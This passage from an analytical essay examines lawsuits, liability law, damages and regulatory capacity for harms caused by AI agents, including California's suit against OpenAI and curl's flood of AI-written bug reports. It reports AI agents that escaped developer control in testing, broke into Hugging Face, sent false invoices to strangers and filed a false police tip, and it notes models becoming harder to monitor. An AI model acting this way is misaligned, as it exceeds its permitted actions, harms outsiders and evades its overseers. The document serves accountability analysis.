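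State attorneys general can act when individual victims can't or won't. Fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI after it admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reported their letter on 3 August, 13 days after the admission. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to keep every relevant document and message. They also asked it to protect employees who reported wrongdoing and to stop the tests until it could show they were safe.

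A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for destroying any. The letter made it hard for OpenAI to claim that it had not expected a lawsuit.

Alabama then issued a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence, as *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (Gold, 2026) reported in late August. In November, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported another subpoena from Delaware. *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026) reported that the group had already asked OpenAI for documents on other matters in June.

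On 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's admission, California sued the company. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, a claim New Mexico also used against Meta. California is seeking changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties and any profits OpenAI made from the conduct. Newsday reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press that California was singling it out over a problem every major AI developer has found, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it had introduced since July.

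The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. The two figures may not count the same things, since some of the 80 may have harmed nobody outside the company. Even so, the state, which can demand evidence, learned of about four times as many failures as the company had published.

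California learned little about most of them. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A lawsuit gives the state a stronger tool, called discovery. Before an American civil trial, each side has to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A judge can order a company to comply and punish it if it refuses.

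Discovery could establish when OpenAI first knew about the wiki, who decided to say nothing, and what happened in the other incidents. It could also resolve conflicting accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff detected suspicious activity and then contacted Hugging Face. California alleges that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. Dated messages between the two companies should show which account is right, and therefore whether the developer or the victim made the connection.

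Discovery in a lawsuit usually begins only after somebody has noticed a harm, named a defendant and persuaded a judge to let the case continue. Judges often keep commercially sensitive documents confidential, and a settlement can end the case before a trial makes them public.

### What a victim has to prove

If the recipients of the false invoices find out about the directory company and sue, it might first argue that nobody told the agent to bill strangers. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out part of that defence. Under this law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The directory company could still argue that it could not have foreseen the mistake, that something else caused the loss, or that the developer shares the blame. The law also doesn't help anyone find out whose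 agent it was.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive gives claimants more help with evidence. It covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants need not prove that the maker was careless, but they still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

Two rules make this easier. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. That is a substantial change in countries where courts rarely order a company to open its files to an opponent. Courts must also presume some facts unless the maker disproves them:

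- that the product was defective, if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use
- that the defect caused the damage, if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes
- either or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely

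The directive covers death and medically recognised psychological harm, so it could help a family in Garcia's position, but it would not help most victims of the 2026 agent incidents. Only individuals can claim, which excludes Hugging Face and the small businesses that paid the false invoices. An individual who paid one could not claim either, because the directive does not compensate people who lose only money. It also applies only to products that a company has released or put into service, and most of the 2026 incidents came from models still in training or testing. Victims outside the directive have to rely on ordinary national law, which usually requires them to prove fault.

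### Damages large enough to deter

Even when some victims win, the company may pay for only a fraction of the harm it does. If each harm costs H and only a share p of harms lead to liability, ordinary damages make the company pay p × H on average. To make the average payment equal the harm, a court has to award a larger sum, D, in the cases that succeed:

p × D = H, so D = H / p

In the earlier example of Shavell's model, an accident did $100,000 of harm and victims sued one time in 25. The company spent $1,000 on care, when the best amount for society was $9,000. Dividing the harm by the 1/25 chance of a lawsuit gives an award of $2.5 million. The company would pay this after only one accident in 25, so its expected cost per accident would equal the $100,000 of harm, and it would choose to spend $9,000 on care.

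The formula works only if the company can pay. A company with $500,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so an accident costs it $20,000 on average. It would spend about $3,500 on care, and the probability of an accident would be 22 per cent instead of 10.

A court would make the same mistake if it thought that one harm in five led to liability and set the award at $500,000. Estimating p requires some idea of how many harms went undetected, which the record of agent incidents doesn't show. The share also varies from one harm to another. An intrusion into a company with a security team has a good chance of being discovered, so damages for it need little multiplication, while damages for a harm visible only in the developer's logs need much more.

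American courts can add punitive damages to compensation, but constitutional limits would often keep the total below H / p. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. In the example, punitive damages would have to be 24 times the compensation. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but the formula would also apply to a careful company.

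Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, extends this reasoning to disasters in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and the courts might not survive the worst ones, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent them. Weil proposes that courts act earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The company would compensate the victim and also pay punitive damages based on the catastrophe it had risked.

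To see what this requires, suppose a developer's work carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that would do $100 billion of harm beyond what anyone could collect. The expected harm is $100 million a year. The punitive damages needed in each near-miss case are then

$100 million / number of successful near-miss cases per year

| Successful near-miss cases | Punitive damages needed in each |
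|---|---|
| Two a year | $50 million |
| One every ten years | $1 billion |
| One every thousand years | $100 billion |

The largest developers could pay the amount in the first row, and perhaps the one in the second. In the last row, near misses are as rare as the catastrophe, and the award is again more than a company could pay. Weil accepts that the proposal works poorly for dangers that give few warnings, and has no firm view of how common warnings will be. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the most dangerous systems will not make clumsy mistakes first, there may be no lawsuit in which to award damages for the risk.

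The proposal could also encourage developers to prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger. A company might stop its agents from emailing strangers, which would end the false invoices but would not stop an agent from breaking into a hospital. Weil would therefore make the size of the award depend heavily on whether the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk. To decide that, a court would need expert evidence about a disaster that has never happened.

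Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that victims could collect more than the company's own assets. Insurers would then have a financial reason to inspect developers before an accident. The requirement would work only if insurers were willing to sell this coverage, and some are now excluding AI from policies that involve far smaller risks.

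## Whether AI helps people find harm or overwhelms them

Complaints, lawsuits and news stories all start when someone examines something closely, and AI changes how much one person can examine. Narayanan and Kapoor have more reason to expect institutions to cope if AI helps investigators at least as much as it helps those who cause harm. Christiano fears that automated systems will become too complex for people to keep up with. In 2026 AI made problems much easier to find and report, but people still had to check the reports and act on them, and some struggled to keep pace.

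### How investigators used AI

The researchers who found the agents' posts on DseWiki began without a particular site in mind. By their own account, which Willison quotes, they asked Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to list kinds of website software that an agent might be able to write to. Its answer included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. They then used a script to ask more about each kind. When asked for leading examples, Kimi put UseModWiki second among the wikis. DseWiki's software appears to be based on UseModWiki.

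A programmer who remembered the web of the early 2000s could probably have drawn up a similar list of old wiki software, so the model mainly saved the researchers from having to find such a person. They still had to suspect that other agents were active and recognise that the posts were not ordinary spam. DseWiki's moderator had seen the same posts since June but had no reason to suspect AI agents, and the list would not have provided one.

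The next search was easier because the researchers had published their data. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, the German researcher who shared further sites within hours, had given that data to an AI agent. An agent can search far more pages in an evening than a person can, but people still had to check what it found. Axios reports that much of the activity on the volunteers' list had not been independently confirmed.

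Hugging Face used an open-weight model to work out what its intruders had done, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. A person would have needed a long time to read the attack log and put its events in order. A company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send attack records to an AI developer. In this case, that developer might have been the one whose agents had broken in. Hugging Face's staff still had to decide what to shut down and whom to tell. No model could have identified the culprit from that log, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records.

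### Reports to the curl project

When searching for harm takes less effort, somebody has more reports to read. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs in most phones, cars and televisions, have dealt with this problem since 2024. In *The pressure* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the project's founder, describes spending almost all his working days on reports of security flaws.

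From 2019 curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting genuine flaws. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 flaws, and for years more than 15 per cent of submissions were genuine. AI then made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that did not exist, which could take a long time to disprove. In 2025 the share of genuine reports fell below 5 per cent.

Attempts to filter the reports mostly failed. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming discouraged some of them, but not enough.

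The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April false reports were no longer a problem, but there were more reports than ever. The table's last column is a rough calculation that assumes 100 reports in 2024.

| Period | Number of reports | Share confirmed as security flaws | Confirmed flaws per 100 reports in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
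| 2024 | 100 | About 15% | About 15 |
| 2025 | More than twice as many as in 2024 | Under 5% | Fewer than 13 |
| Spring 2026 | 4 to 5 times as many as in 2024 | 15–16% | 60 to 80 |

Ending the payments probably drove away people who were hoping for easy money, but AI models were also getting better at finding real flaws, and the two causes can't be separated using the figures. Rewarding people for uncovering harm by AI agents, as the CFTC rewarded the whistleblower in the Sarao case, could also attract false reports. Like the CFTC, curl paid only for reports that proved correct, but that did not deter people who could produce a report in minutes and lost nothing if it was wrong. Stenberg considered charging a small fee for each report but decided against it, partly because it would put off people with real findings. A fee would be even more likely to deter someone who had lost $12 to a false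 invoice.

Some people told Stenberg to ignore anything written by AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he answers that AI-written reports are now mostly accurate, so ignoring them would leave users exposed to real flaws. The maintainers instead refused all reports throughout July, except from customers with paid support contracts. They feared a surge of reports when they reopened in August. Only seven arrived in the first week, and one described a real flaw, according to Stenberg's weekly update of 7 August 2026.

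The relief did not last. Around the start of September the maintainers stopped assessing reports for a few days to finish a release, then returned to an "extensive queue" (Stenberg's update, 5 September 2026). The October release fixed 22 flaws, and the project brought it forward because one of them was rated "high", a rating curl had given only two other flaws since 2021 (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). Somebody who found that flaw in early July would have had to wait a month to report it, while an attacker with the same AI tools could have used it at once.

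In November Anthropic's free scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed security flaws in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The last was wrong, and its suggested repair would have created the security flaw it was meant to fix. Stenberg notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that AI tends to find faults no user has run into. These may be worth fixing, but they compete for attention with problems already affecting people.

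By November 2026, the curl project had confirmed 81 security flaws that year, nearly as many as its bug bounty had produced in almost seven years. AI therefore helped people find flaws, but the same reports exhausted the people handling them. A consumer agency would have a harder time, because reports to curl often include code that reproduces the fault, and the maintainers can fix it themselves.

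### What a fixed staff will miss

To see what false reports do to such an agency, suppose it receives 50 real reports of harm a month and has enough staff to examine 100 reports. If the staff can't tell real from false without reading them, and choose at random when there are too many, then

real reports examined = R × min(1, C / (R + F))

R is the number of real reports, F is the number of false ones, and C is the number the staff can examine. The agency could also filter reports before staff examine them. The filter in the table discards 95 per cent of false reports but also 10 per cent of real ones. All the numbers are invented.

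| False reports a month | Real reports missed without a filter | Real reports missed with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| 450 | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| 4,950 | 49 of 50 | About 35 of 50 |

The filter does more harm than good when there are few false reports, and is very useful when there are several hundred. With several thousand, even a filter this accurate lets through more false reports than the staff can handle, so staff miss most of the real ones. Real victims also use chatbots to write their complaints, especially if they are not fluent in the agency's language. A stricter filter that discards text because it looks machine-written would therefore reject reports from some of the people who find it hardest to complain.

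Filters don't help if the reports are real. If 500 real reports arrive each month and the staff can still examine only 100, the queue grows by 400 a month. After six months, 2,400 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait two years. By then, a developer that keeps its logs for 30 days would have deleted the evidence.

Japan's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has faced a surge of this second kind. Companies there must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The commission's *Recent Trends in Leaks of Personal Data Through Unauthorised Access* (2026) lists 166 reports of unauthorised access in April, 303 in September (about 10 a day) and 830 in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day). According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the total since April had already reached 2,094, compared with 1,256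 for the whole of the previous financial year, and attackers are thought to have used AI in many of the cases.

These reports came from companies describing their own breaches, so there is no reason to think that many were false. But the 830 reports may represent fewer than 830 attacks, because a company and the contractor that handles its data may both report the same breach, and one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers. In 197 of the October reports, the number of people affected was still unknown, so the commission could not have ranked those cases by size. The figures count only the reports received, not how quickly anyone dealt with them. On 2 November, however, the Japanese government's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) announced that it was strengthening its advice line for people worried that their data had leaked.

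AI could ease this kind of overload by grouping related reports. If 300 companies report breaches that all began at one cloud provider, a model could link the reports so that investigators open one case instead of 300. It could also group a thousand complaints about the same false invoice.

Grouping works only if the reports come from different people. The earlier argument that twelve reports in a month would justify an inquiry fails if one person can have an agent write all twelve in different styles. A rival of the directory company could then trigger an investigation at almost no cost, and an agency fooled a few times might discount real clusters too. The agency could require complainants to prove their identity, but this would discourage some real victims and people who fear retaliation.

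An overloaded agency can also decide that small problems no longer count. The curl maintainers have done this by raising the standard a flaw must meet to get their lowest security rating, which is sensible for flaws that are very unlikely to hurt anyone. But a consumer agency that ranked complaints by the size of each loss would drop complaints about the $12 invoices first, even if ten thousand people had paid them.

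### Who holds the tools and the records

The investigators of 2026 could use AI without a developer's permission, but they could search only the records that agents had left in public, sometimes in unlikely places. Kenneth DeGraff, another independent researcher, traced activity to a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. Nolan reports that agents had requested one of the university's news pages tens of thousands of times, which left their queries for FBI crime data in a log anyone could read.

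A better model would help outsiders search more of these public traces, but it could not help them find an agent that had left none. The false tip to the Philadelphia police and the visa applications came to light only through Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic could not have reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts without automatic scanning. Better AI therefore widens the gap between what developers and outsiders can find, unless outsiders get access to the same records.

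So far, developers have set the terms of that access. The outside researchers who briefly examined the Hugging Face intrusion at OpenAI's offices took no payment, according to Redwood Research. Their work did not cover the earlier incidents during training, how OpenAI ran its own investigation, or what the company planned to change. Faster tools would have helped them read more of the records from the week of the breach, but not those from May and June, when most of the incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page happened.

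Developers' own records may also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. If that continues, a developer with complete logs and powerful search tools could still overlook misbehaviour, and outsiders would be even less likely to find it.

A regulator with the legal power to demand records could have both the data and the means to read it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had both when its researchers used the London Stock Exchange's full message records to find a cost that no investor had noticed. With AI agents there would be far more records to read, and AI has already proved useful for this kind of reading. California may be the first to try this on a large scale, if discovery in its lawsuit against OpenAI produces more logs than its lawyers could read.
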